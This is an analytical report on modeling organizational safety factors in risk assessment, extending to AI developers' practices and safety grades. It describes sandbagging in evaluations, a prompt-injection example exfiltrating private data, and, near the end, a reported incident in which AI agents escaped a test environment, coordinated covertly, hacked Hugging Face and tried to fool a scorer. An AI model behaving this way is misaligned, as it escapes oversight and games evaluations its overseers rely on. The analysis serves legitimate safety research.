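The correlation of −0.24 between climate and later injuries is the most relevant figure for a risk model, because only a score taken before the injuries can predict them. It is modest. Roughly 58% of groups with a below-average climate would have above-average injuries, compared with 42% of groups with an above-average climate. The −0.29 for climate measured after injuries suggests that injuries also worsen the climate, as workers who have seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's precautions. The two figures are too close, and the samples too small, to say which effect is larger. An earlier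 meta-analysis by Clarke, which mixed individuals and groups, found a stronger correlation for climate measured before injuries (−0.33) than for climate measured after them (−0.22).

Christian and colleagues found that, among individuals, a better safety climate was correlated less strongly with injuries that workers reported themselves (−0.13) than with injuries in medical or official records (−0.20). This is the opposite of what we would expect if the correlation arose, as some suspect, because unhappy workers report both a bad climate and more injuries.

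Beus and colleagues also estimated that, after allowing for chance, the true correlation ranges from −0.65 to 0.18 across settings, so in some workplaces a better climate may not go with fewer injuries. Climate predicted injuries less well as the follow-up period grew, and its length accounted for 39% of the differences between the 11 samples. The average follow-up was only about nine months.

Newer work has not replaced these figures. He et al. (2019), in *How it safety climate formed*, cite both meta-analyses as evidence that climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes. The link is robust in the sense that studies keep finding it, but it is not strong.

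A risk model also needs a multiplier, which a correlation does not supply. If injury rates typically vary by a factor of two between similar workplaces, a correlation of −0.24 implies that a workplace with a very poor climate (two standard deviations below average) has about 1.4 times the average injury rate. If rates typically vary by a factor of four, the multiplier is 1.9. SPAR-H, the nuclear method for estimating human error, multiplies the error probability of an action by 5 when work processes are poor. The multipliers are not strictly comparable, since SPAR-H deals with single errors, but the climate data do not support one that large.

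### Would a better climate prevent injuries?

If safety climate is measured before the injuries occur, those injuries cannot have caused a bad score, but a third factor may still have caused both. Old machines, for example, may injure people every year and also lead workers to think poorly of management, and a campaign to improve the climate would not replace the machines.

The same doubt applies to whole industries. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control concluded that some organizations become "highly reliable" through the right attitudes and behavior, such as a constant concern with failure. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that these systems are safe largely because of their design. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that a controller has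 time to correct a mistake. An analyst who credited the low accident rate to culture would overestimate how much copying that culture, without the spacing, would reduce accidents elsewhere.

Christian and colleagues tested a causal chain in which safety climate affects workers' knowledge and motivation, which affect how safely they behave, which in turn affects injuries. The early part of the chain looks strong. Climate correlates at about 0.5 with safe behavior, though both measures mostly come from workers' own ratings. Safety knowledge correlates at 0.61 with safe behavior but only −0.11 with injuries, and the latter estimate, from three samples with 461 people, is not distinguishable from zero.

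An experiment would be a better test. In a few of the studies that Christian and colleagues pooled, researchers changed management practices instead of only measuring them. One study covered 33 groups of equipment maintenance workers and counted minor accidents ("microaccidents"). Trials of this kind can show that better supervision prevents cuts and bruises, but they are far too small to show an effect on explosions.

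### Injury rates and Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that it was managing the hazards of its refining processes acceptably.

Suppose a refinery records 20 injuries a year, of which 19 are falls, strains and cuts and one comes from a leak or fire. A campaign for gloves and handrails prevents a quarter of the falls, strains and cuts, while neglected maintenance doubles the number of injuries from leaks and fires. Management sees total injuries fall by almost a fifth, from 20 to about 16, even though leaks and fires have become twice as likely.

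Underreporting can also distort injury records. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers leave up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear punishment. If that fear is greatest where the safety culture is worst, those workplaces will look safer than they are.

The climate studies share part of this problem, because most of them count minor injuries. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.26 between climate and later injuries in the nine samples that included minor injuries, but only −0.08 in the two that were limited to injuries serious enough that US employers must report them. Those two samples had only 50 groups in total, so the difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that the link gets stronger as accidents get worse.

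### Leaks and fires at 62 sites

The Baker panel also surveyed workers at BP's US refineries about process safety, meaning the control of hazardous chemicals and operations. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, used some of the panel's questions to study a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous substances. They surveyed 7,728 employees across 62 sites, averaged the answers by site, and compared them with each site's record of spills, fires and property damage in the year before the survey and the year after. Because the sites all had the same owner, they shared top management and a definition of an incident.

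The table shows how some of the 12 survey items correlated with "Level 2" environmental incidents, the more serious of the two numbered levels common enough to analyze.

| Employees agree that | Incidents in the year before | Incidents in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| The site does routine housekeeping well | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| Staff promptly correct safety problems | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| Systems prevent large backlogs | −0.29 | −0.25 |
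| The site investigates every incident seriously | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| Managers focus on process safety in audits | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Operators may act at once, including by shutting down | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The items that describe visible conditions were the best predictors. Those closest to the usual idea of a safety culture, such as management attention and the authority to shut down, predicted almost nothing.

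Some of these correlations may be due to chance. For environmental incidents alone, the study tested 96 correlations and found seven that passed the usual 5% threshold, when about five would be expected to pass by chance. The −0.42 for housekeeping is harder to dismiss, since the chance of finding at least one correlation that strong among 96 unrelated pairs is only about 6%. Simple correlations also don't account for site size, and a large site has more pipes that can leak and may be harder to keep tidy.

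Even if the housekeeping result is real, untidiness may be only a sign of poor maintenance, as with the untidy workshops mentioned earlier. Payne and colleagues also had to leave out the worst category, which included property damage above $150,000, because such incidents were too rare to analyze. The incidents they did analyze are much closer to the accidents in a PRA than sprained ankles are, but still far less severe than a disaster.

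### Finding the links in documents

Because few studies have tested this link directly, one research group has tried to assemble evidence from the existing literature. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi's 2007 thesis introduced a framework called SoTeRiA (Socio-Technical Risk Analysis), which separates safety culture from safety climate and places the organization's practices between them. In this framework, culture influences practices such as training, which then influence what employees perceive and how they work. Because surveys measure perceptions, the separation keeps a survey score from being treated as a measure of the underlying culture and practices.

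Pence, Sakurahara and colleagues explain how to build such a model in *Data-theoretic methodology and computational platform to quantify organizational factors*. The analyst starts with the plant's existing event trees and fault trees, identifies the tasks, such as maintenance, that affect the events in those trees, and maps the steps of each task. The analyst then adds the teams that do the work and the practices, climate and culture that influence them.

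A tool called DT-BASE helps analysts draw a detailed causal diagram from published theory and set its starting probabilities, partly automatically, using information from academic articles, industry procedures and regulatory standards. A second tool, DT-SITE, then updates those probabilities with data extracted from a particular plant's event reports. Pence and colleagues applied the approach to training at a nuclear plant, and the result feeds into the experience and training factor in human reliability analysis.

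The more weight the analyst gives the documents, the less the plant's own data change the estimate. Suppose the analyst estimates from the documents that training is inadequate 30% of the time, and the plant's records show inadequate training in 2 of 20 cases. If the analyst treats the documents as equivalent to 50 observed cases, the updated estimate is 17/70, or 24%. If the analyst treats them as equivalent to only five, it is 14%. With SPAR-H's multiplier of 10 for low experience, the average probability of a failed diagnosis is 0.032 with the first estimate and 0.023 with the second.

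Choosing a weight is a difficult judgment. Ten articles that repeat one study provide only that study's evidence, and a standard that requires yearly training reflects what regulators think is important, not how many errors the training prevents. DT-BASE has an advantage over unexplained expert estimates because the source of each link is easier to trace, but it cannot extract an effect that nobody has measured.

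### Is culture a component?

A more basic criticism is that such models should not include culture at all. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn against treating safety culture as something engineers can install like an operating system. In their view, its elements have no predictable effect on risk. Culture determines which actions people regard as possible and legitimate, but does not ensure that people take them. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, several engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below those the rockets were designed for. Their warnings reached managers, but the launch went ahead because the pressure to launch prevailed.

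The average effect of an organizational factor on accident risk can be worth knowing even if its effect in each case is unpredictable, just as the average risk from smoking is worth knowing although nobody can say which smokers will fall ill. But the average is a poor guide when the effect depends heavily on other factors, as the Challenger case suggests it does.

Splitting "culture" into parts works better. Suppose that staff who know of a fatal flaw report it 50% of the time in an open culture and 20% of the time in a closed one. At one company, managers have agreed in advance to stop the launch after such a report, and they do so 80% of the time. An open culture there raises the chance of stopping a flawed launch from 16% to 40%. At another company, managers argue each case afresh and stop the launch 10% of the time, so an open culture raises the chance only from 2% to 5%. Multiplying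 the risk of a flawed launch by a single factor for culture would be badly wrong for at least one of the companies, but a Bayesian network with one node for speaking up and another for the response can represent both.

This answers the claim that culture cannot go into a model, but part of the criticism still holds. The managers' response is hard to estimate because a serious warning seldom coincides with an expensive launch. Copying a practice also doesn't guarantee its effect. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little influence when the others saw the dissent as a formality. An audit that checks whether a company has an official critic may therefore give the same grade to a company whose managers obey the critic and one whose managers ignore the critic.

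### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to the building blocks of PRA. A fault tree starts from component failures, but a system can cause an accident while every part does what its designers intended. In her view, safety depends on control and feedback: who gives instructions, who receives information about the results, and whether the two match. Kroll and colleagues mention a midair collision that raised the question of whether pilots must obey an automatic traffic warning or a controller may overrule it. The warning device and the radio can both work perfectly while giving the crew contradictory orders.

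An analyst can put that situation in a fault tree, because a basic event need not be a broken part. "The controller contradicts the warning" could be a basic event, and airlines could count how often it happens, but it is hard to think of beforehand. An analyst can go through a list of components and ask about each pump, but has no comparable prompt to ask about two sound instructions that conflict. The probability from a PRA covers only the sequences that someone has listed, and an organizational node that adjusts those sequences does not account for any that are missing.

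Leveson and colleagues raise a further problem with backups, which is that confidence in them can lead people to take more risks. Challenger's rocket joints had two rubber seals, and the failure of the first led the second to fail. Confidence in the second seal had also helped to persuade managers that a cold launch was safe. Suppose that the first seal fails in 10% of cold launches and that, without a backup, managers would launch in the cold 5% of the time. The chance of an accident would be 0.5% per launch. A backup that works half the time would halve this if managers launched in the cold no more often than before. If the backup makes them willing to launch in the cold 20% of the time, however, the chance rises to 1%, double what it was without a backup.

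Common-cause calculations miss this effect because it works through the managers' behavior, which the backup has changed. The SAM framework, which links management policies to actions and actions to accidents, can include it if the analyst lets the probability of a cold launch depend on the design. The analyst would still need evidence of how managers respond to a new safeguard. Leveson and colleagues prefer to remove the hazard where possible, and regard redundancy as among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe.

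A risk model is part of this feedback. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, bond losses tied to rising rates set off the run that destroyed the bank. A model's formulas can't prevent people from changing its assumptions in this way, but outside review of those assumptions can make it harder.

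### Drift and dynamic models

Organizations also change between assessments. For example, a crew skips a check, nothing goes wrong, and skipping it becomes normal. Safety researchers call this gradual slide "drift toward failure". In the climate studies, predictions weaken over time, as one would expect if scores go out of date. The grades in Risk_OMT, the Norwegian leak model, would go out of date in the same way.

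Dynamic models try to calculate the drift. In system dynamics, a kind of simulation, quantities such as workload and vigilance raise and lower one another over time. As a simple illustration, suppose that vigilance is 1 just after an incident and falls by 5% each quiet month, and that

monthly chance of a leak = 0.5% + 4.5% × (1 − vigilance)

After one year without a leak, vigilance is 0.54 and the chance of a leak is 2.6% a month. After two years, the chance is 3.7% a month. A model based on an audit done just after the incident would still give 0.5%, about a fifth of the average monthly chance over those two years.

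Pence and colleagues point out that early simulations of this kind left out the detailed fault trees of a PRA. Mohaghegh-Ahmadabadi combined simulation with fault trees in an airline maintenance example. The simulation tracked safety culture, financial stress and the condition of the staff, while a Bayesian network and fault trees modeled maintenance quality and the risk to the aircraft. Pence and colleagues likewise keep a nuclear plant's existing trees and connect simulations to them. They consider a fully dynamic PRA impractical in the short term because the industry and its regulator have built so much on static PRA.

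Dynamic models show that drift is no reason to leave organizations out of a PRA, but these models need numbers that are even scarcer than those in a static model. In the example, the chance of a leak after two years would be 2.2% a month if vigilance fell by 2% a month instead of 5%, and 4.6% a month if it fell by 10%. A company has the least reason to measure vigilance during the quiet period, but it would have to do so repeatedly then to tell these rates apart.

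Frequent measurements of something simpler, such as the number of overdue repairs, could keep the model closer to the plant's present condition, but they would not make sudden changes predictable. A merger or a new chief executive can alter a company's priorities within weeks, and a simulation of gradual decline does not include such a change unless the analyst adds it. After such an event, the analyst should give the last survey little weight until the staff have answered a new one.

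## How current AI risk models treat the developer

A risk model could treat an AI company much as the Norwegian leak models treat a platform's owner, as an organization whose staffing and priorities change how often its safeguards fail. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, 2017) presents an early fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than people. The tree leaves some room for this approach because its events cover human research, development and management as well as features of the AI itself. Barrett and Baum took the structure from published literature and offered it as a foundation for later estimates.

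Three newer proposals go further toward quantifying risk. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) turns PRA into a guided review of a whole AI system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, describes a six-step way to model particular attacks, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Steve Barrett, Murray et al., 2025) applies it to cybercrime. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) proposes a Bayesian network to show how close an AI model is to an intolerable level of risk.

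| Proposal | Contents of the model | Source of the numbers | Treatment of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Steps leading from a system's features to harm | An assessor or, preferably, a team | Assessors record them, and a bypassed safeguard can be a step |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers, attempts, chance of success, damage | Past data, experts and language models | Analysts compare them with the estimated risk afterward |
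| Jackson and colleagues | Attackers' use of AI, defenses, outcome of an attack | Tests, incident data and experts | Measured performance, such as refusal rates, informs the nodes |

All three groups expect AI developers to use their models. The developer's own conduct is harder to find in them.

### Tracing harm from the system's features

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that ordinary fault trees suit equipment with known ways of failing, but that an AI system may fail in new ways. In their method, assessors therefore examine features in four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge (of biology, for example), affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act) and impact domains (the parts of society or nature it might harm). Assessors imagine each feature at its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed, then trace what could go wrong. In one example,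 an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions in an AI system's knowledge base. The system later retrieves the document, follows the instructions and sends private data to an outsider.

Assessors rate each scenario's severity from 1 to 6 and its likelihood from 0 to 8. The top likelihood band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom one starts at one in a trillion. To choose a band, they can divide the scenario into conditional steps:

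P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

When team members disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion.

The four categories do not include the developer, but the method can include the actions of organizations. In one sample step, a laboratory makes a DNA sequence without a safety review, and the failure rate of human oversight counts as evidence about likelihood. An assessor could likewise add a step in which the AI company skips a test.

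However, the scoring would hide much of the effect. A lapse that raised a scenario's probability from 12% to 36% would leave it in the top likelihood band. The overall score is the highest risk level of any scenario, so a weakness at the developer that worsened many moderate scenarios might not change the overall score. Wisakanto and colleagues accept coarse answers so that they can cover many kinds of harm.

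### From test scores to yearly damage

SaferAI's models are narrower. Analysts choose an attacker, a target and a type of attack, then calculate

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

They estimate each factor first without AI and then with it. Suppose that 200 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 300 groups, eight attempts, 4% and $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to about $115 million, almost six times as much, even though no factor has more than doubled.

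Benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, connect this calculation to a particular AI model. Experts look at about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark such as Cybench, a collection of hacking challenges. For each task, they estimate the factor assuming the AI model can solve that task and easier ones, but usually not harder ones. Analysts can then convert a new model's score into a damage estimate without convening another panel of experts.

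The experts follow the IDEA protocol and give a best guess, a low value, a high value and a level of confidence. With 12 factors and five tasks, each expert gives 240 numbers per round. One scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. Barrett and colleagues recruited nine cybersecurity experts for a single scenario and tried using language models to produce estimates on a larger scale. One expert checked the language models' estimates of AI's effect for implausible values.

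Murray and colleagues also tested a reviewer of the figures without AI by falsifying three of 12 probabilities. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was attentive, but it does not show that the other nine probabilities were right.

One sample question for the experts is what a criminal group could do with "full access" to the AI model, so the answer assumes that the developer does not stop the attackers. Murray and colleagues consider safeguards later, when they compare the protection in place with the protection needed to stay below a risk threshold. In the example above, suppose that safeguards either deny attackers all help from the AI or do nothing. If they work with probability 0.9, the expected damage is about $30 million. If they work with probability 0.6, it is about $58 million. This drop in the developer's reliability nearly doubles the expected damage,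 yet reliability is not one of the four factors.

### Tests that understate what a model can do

The developer also affects the test score. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume accurate evaluations of the AI model. A score can be too low because testers did not try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, or because the model deliberately performed badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to be a massive common cause of underestimated risk once analysts represent it explicitly. They think its probability would matter more than any other parameter.

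Wisakanto and colleagues think that red teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behavior, probably normally fails to bring out a system's full capabilities. Part of this problem is organizational, although they do not present it that way. How hard testers try depends on their time, skill and tools, and on whether managers would delay a launch after a worrying result. Because several scenarios may rely on the same benchmark, adding more scenarios would not average out the error.

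A node for inadequate testing would need at least two parents: the testers' effort and the AI model's honesty during tests. Careless testing can lead a company to underestimate a model's capabilities even if the model is honest, and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model) can go undetected even at a well-run company. The testers' effort doesn't always reflect the developer's, because outside evaluators may do some of the testing.

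### Safeguards as nodes

In the threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues criticize AI companies for treating risk as a yes-or-no question about what a model can do. They propose breaking a written threshold into measurable variables instead. Their example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The sample network includes the quality of AI-written text and email filtering, and its final node is whether an employee opens a malicious message.

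Analysts already have some evidence. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in an automated, personalized message, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. As evidence about defenses, they suggest refusal rates, the time a defender needs to contain an attack, and studies of how well employees respond to retraining. When data are scarce, analysts would treat an expert's opinion as a set of imaginary observations, as Risk_OMT does with audit scores.

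An analyst can enter a refusal rate without assuming that the safeguard works perfectly. Jackson and colleagues also want a realistic estimate of a defense's cost and of the probability that people will apply it properly. That probability could depend on an organizational node in the model. Suppose a filter blocks 94% of phishing requests in tests, but mistakes by an overstretched team leave it switched off 5% of the time. The share of requests that get through rises from 6% to 10.7%, an increase that tests of the working filter would not reveal.

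The network is still an illustration. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of information in published reports but no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities.

### Assumed independence

In the workshop paper introduced earlier, which draws on a meeting of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The number of pairs that might be related rises from ten with five parameters to 45 with ten. Modeling those relationships can add parameters so uncertain that the risk model gets no better.

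SaferAI's models avoid some of the problem. Experts estimate the probability of each step of an attack assuming the earlier steps succeeded, and multiplying these conditional probabilities is correct even when the steps are related. Each run of the simulation that combines the estimates takes all its values from one expert, so that expert's tendency to give high or low answers is preserved across the steps.

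Murray and colleagues treat alternative routes to the same goal as independent. They also ignore any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier crimes probably attract more criminals. Suppose there is a 50% chance of 100 attackers with a 1% success rate and a 50% chance of 300 attackers with a 3% success rate. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is five, but multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives four.

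Murray and colleagues also simplify by setting the noisy-OR term for unlisted causes to zero, so their estimates cover only the attack routes in the diagram. Participants at the workshop thought that, for similar reasons, many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk. From a lower bound, an assessor can conclude that a risk is too high, but not that a model is safe to release.

The workshop's example of dependence concerns an AI model's skills. A developer's safeguards can also depend on one another, because the same company trains the model to refuse, watches for misuse and closes criminals' accounts. An analyst could represent the AI's skills correctly and still miss this shared cause.

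### Language models in place of experts

Human panels are expensive, and few people know both AI and a field such as cybercrime well. Murray and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate the experts. The model first analyzes a benchmark task and describes what an AI able to solve it could do. It then proposes a range, checks the range for too much or too little confidence, and gives an estimate with reasons. They repeat this with five invented profiles, such as a specialist in simulated attacks who cares about what works in practice, and average the results.

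The estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task and changed in sensible directions when the researchers altered the attacker's ability or the target's defenses. Estimates based on two benchmarks of similar skills differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The trend in the language model's estimates and the reasons it gave closely matched those of one of the two groups of human experts used for comparison. The model tended to predict less practical help from an AI that had mastered Cybench, on the grounds that the benchmark contains only contest-style challenges.

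These results show that the estimates are coherent, but not that they are accurate. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues point out that the human groups differed from each other, so the standard of comparison is uncertain. Five profiles also provide much less information than five independent experts, because one language model produces all the answers. If the errors of five estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the estimates reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 55% if the errors are independent.

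Some workshop participants were concerned that the method is new and lacks empirical support. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI to judge the danger of AI is circular, and that a capable model may give biased answers if it detects the purpose of the question. They also cite research in which different language models gave inconsistent answers and models favored well-documented contexts. That bias could be a particular problem for a node about the developer, because companies publish their safety policies but much less about how staff follow them. A language model might therefore mostly repeat the policies.

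### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts' estimates of AI risk also depend on what they expect AI to be able to do, and those expectations can be too low. In the threshold paper, Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Lohn and Jackson of how AI might change cyber threats. Lohn and Jackson expected AI to match human experts at phishing, with 30% of people clicking, only in their optimistic predictions of its abilities. In the experiment with personalized messages, published in 2024, AI did match human experts, with 54% of people clicking. This single case is not enough to judge AI forecasts in general.

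Because specialists are scarce, workshop participants suggested partly replacing them with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. Some participants doubted that superforecasters would know enough about the technology. This doubt is hard to settle because, according to the workshop paper, projects such as ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of people and AI systems, have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A larger panel would not help if most of its members were wrong in the same direction.

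Accurate forecasts of AI progress would not guarantee accurate estimates of harm. Someone who underestimates next year's benchmark scores may also overestimate how much damage criminals will do with the new models, so the two errors could partly cancel.

The effect of a poor forecast also depends on the design of the risk model. The first term in the formula used by Wisakanto and colleagues is the probability that a capability exists, so underestimating the pace of AI progress lowers the whole estimate. SaferAI's experts instead estimate what would follow if an AI model could solve a given task, so they do not have to predict when one will. Their estimates still depend on a forecast about AI, because Murray and colleagues favor kinds of attack that have happened before, expecting entirely new ones to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

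### Checking a model without waiting for a catastrophe

Analysts normally test a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but for AI catastrophes there are no outcomes to compare. The workshop participants suggested checking how much the result changes when uncertain inputs vary, and whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same. A stable ranking would not show that the estimate of total risk is correct.

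Parts of a model are easier to test. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without help from AI. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before such studies and then checking whether they were right. They also expect one effect to be visible in crime data. One of their risk models predicts that once AI systems solve nearly all of BountyBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, the average criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks in which it also threatens to publish stolen data. The estimate needs revision if the increase doesn't appear, but if it does, the cause will be harder to establish because both AI and criminals' methods will have changed.

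An uplift study could also compare an AI model with its safeguards on and off. This would measure how well the safeguards worked during the study, but not whether the company keeps them working during a rushed launch or after a key employee leaves. To test that part of a risk model, researchers would need repeated measurements from the company's normal operations.

Who makes those measurements matters too. Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the first version of a risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. They also thought no organization should audit a developer to which it sells other services. This separation matters more if the model has a node for the developer's conduct, because the developer would otherwise be assessing its own conduct, as operations staff partly did in BORA's case study.

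## What can be observed about practices at AI companies

To include a node for the developer's conduct in a risk model, an analyst would need to know who can delay a release, how much time testers get and what happens to a warning. Outsiders can rarely watch any of this. Their evidence comes mostly from company documents, questionnaires that a company may leave unanswered, and employees who talk to reporters. Since July 2026, the evidence has also included one well-documented incident at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

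### Grades for nine companies

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit, gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public sources. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, and five replied: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains the experts knew best. They decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows grades for the three domains closest to organizational practice and the overall grade across all six.

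| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The grades partly measure openness. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble distinguishing a company that tests carefully but publishes little from one that barely tests. It also cannot verify what companies report, and it concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

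Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. If five experts graded each domain, one of them could have kept OpenAI at C+ by raising a single grade from C to B. The difference between Anthropic's B and xAI's F for governance is far too large to result from one such change.

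The institute also organized an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and one of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that statement. If the experts weighted the indicators in that domain equally, getting full marks on this one instead of zero would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07. The effect is small, but larger than the amount by which OpenAI missed a C+. Using outside experts limits the institute's influence, but the institute chose both the experts and the indicators.

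### Authority to delay a release

Formal authority is fairly easy to observe. OpenAI says its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of its foundation's board oversees safety. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove the leaders' power to override the advisory group. The institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' consent.

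Actual delays are better evidence of how companies use this authority. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to more than 40 organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In August, OpenAI delayed its Astra model. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company also halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on new models for two weeks.

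These cases show that both companies can hold back a model when their leaders want to. They don't show whether a safety team could do so against the leaders' wishes, because outsiders don't know how often someone asked for a delay and was refused. Counting unreleased models would not help much either, because not all of them were held back. Anthropic had no plans to release a stronger model it called "Model 2", but it told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising*, 2026).

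### Time and staff for testing

The index covers which dangerous abilities a company tests for, how openly it describes its efforts to elicit them, and whether outsiders can test a model before release. None of the 37 indicators records how many people tested a model or for how long. The survey includes nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, but the companies report on themselves, and four gave no answers.

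A C+ for risk assessment is therefore only indirect evidence about resources. Two companies could publish the same list of tests even if one gave its testers six weeks and the other six days. Direct measures would be the staff-days spent on each test and the days between the final version of a model and the decision to release it. Companies presumably record most of this information.

### Reporting concerns

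Three of the index's indicators cover whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and whether staff appear to feel safe using it. A company can do better on one than on another. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the institute criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say about the company.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to a measurement. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Its chapter on safety and security commits them to promoting a healthy risk culture and gives examples of signs of one. In such a company, leaders explain the risk framework to staff, and staff can challenge decisions. The people who assess risks have enough independence, and their incentives discourage excessive risk-taking. Staff say in anonymous surveys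 that they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to. They use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on their reports. The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate.

Several of these could be expressed as numbers, such as the share of staff who are comfortable raising concerns or the share of reports that led to action. But the Code gives them as examples, and it doesn't set a common questionnaire or require companies to publish the results. Even published scores would have the same weaknesses as culture surveys in other industries.

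A November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

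OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

The article is direct evidence that some people close to the work have serious doubts, but it cannot show how common those doubts are. A reporter looking for worried employees could find two dozen whether 5% of the staff were worried or 60%. Such reports are also ambiguous evidence about a company's culture. Employees may talk to a reporter because managers ignore them or because people at their company are unusually willing to voice doubts. Records of how managers responded to earlier complaints would help distinguish these explanations.

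### Response to incidents: July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that act on computers by themselves) escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and into part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI published a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a longer technical report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, staffed a separate investigation.

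*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had communicated through a shared software service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

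OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to notice that isolation was failing. The table follows the company's own account.

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn of the message board's existence |
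| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to the hacking tests | On-call staff advised that the tests did not have to stop |
| July 5 | Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests that day and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 |

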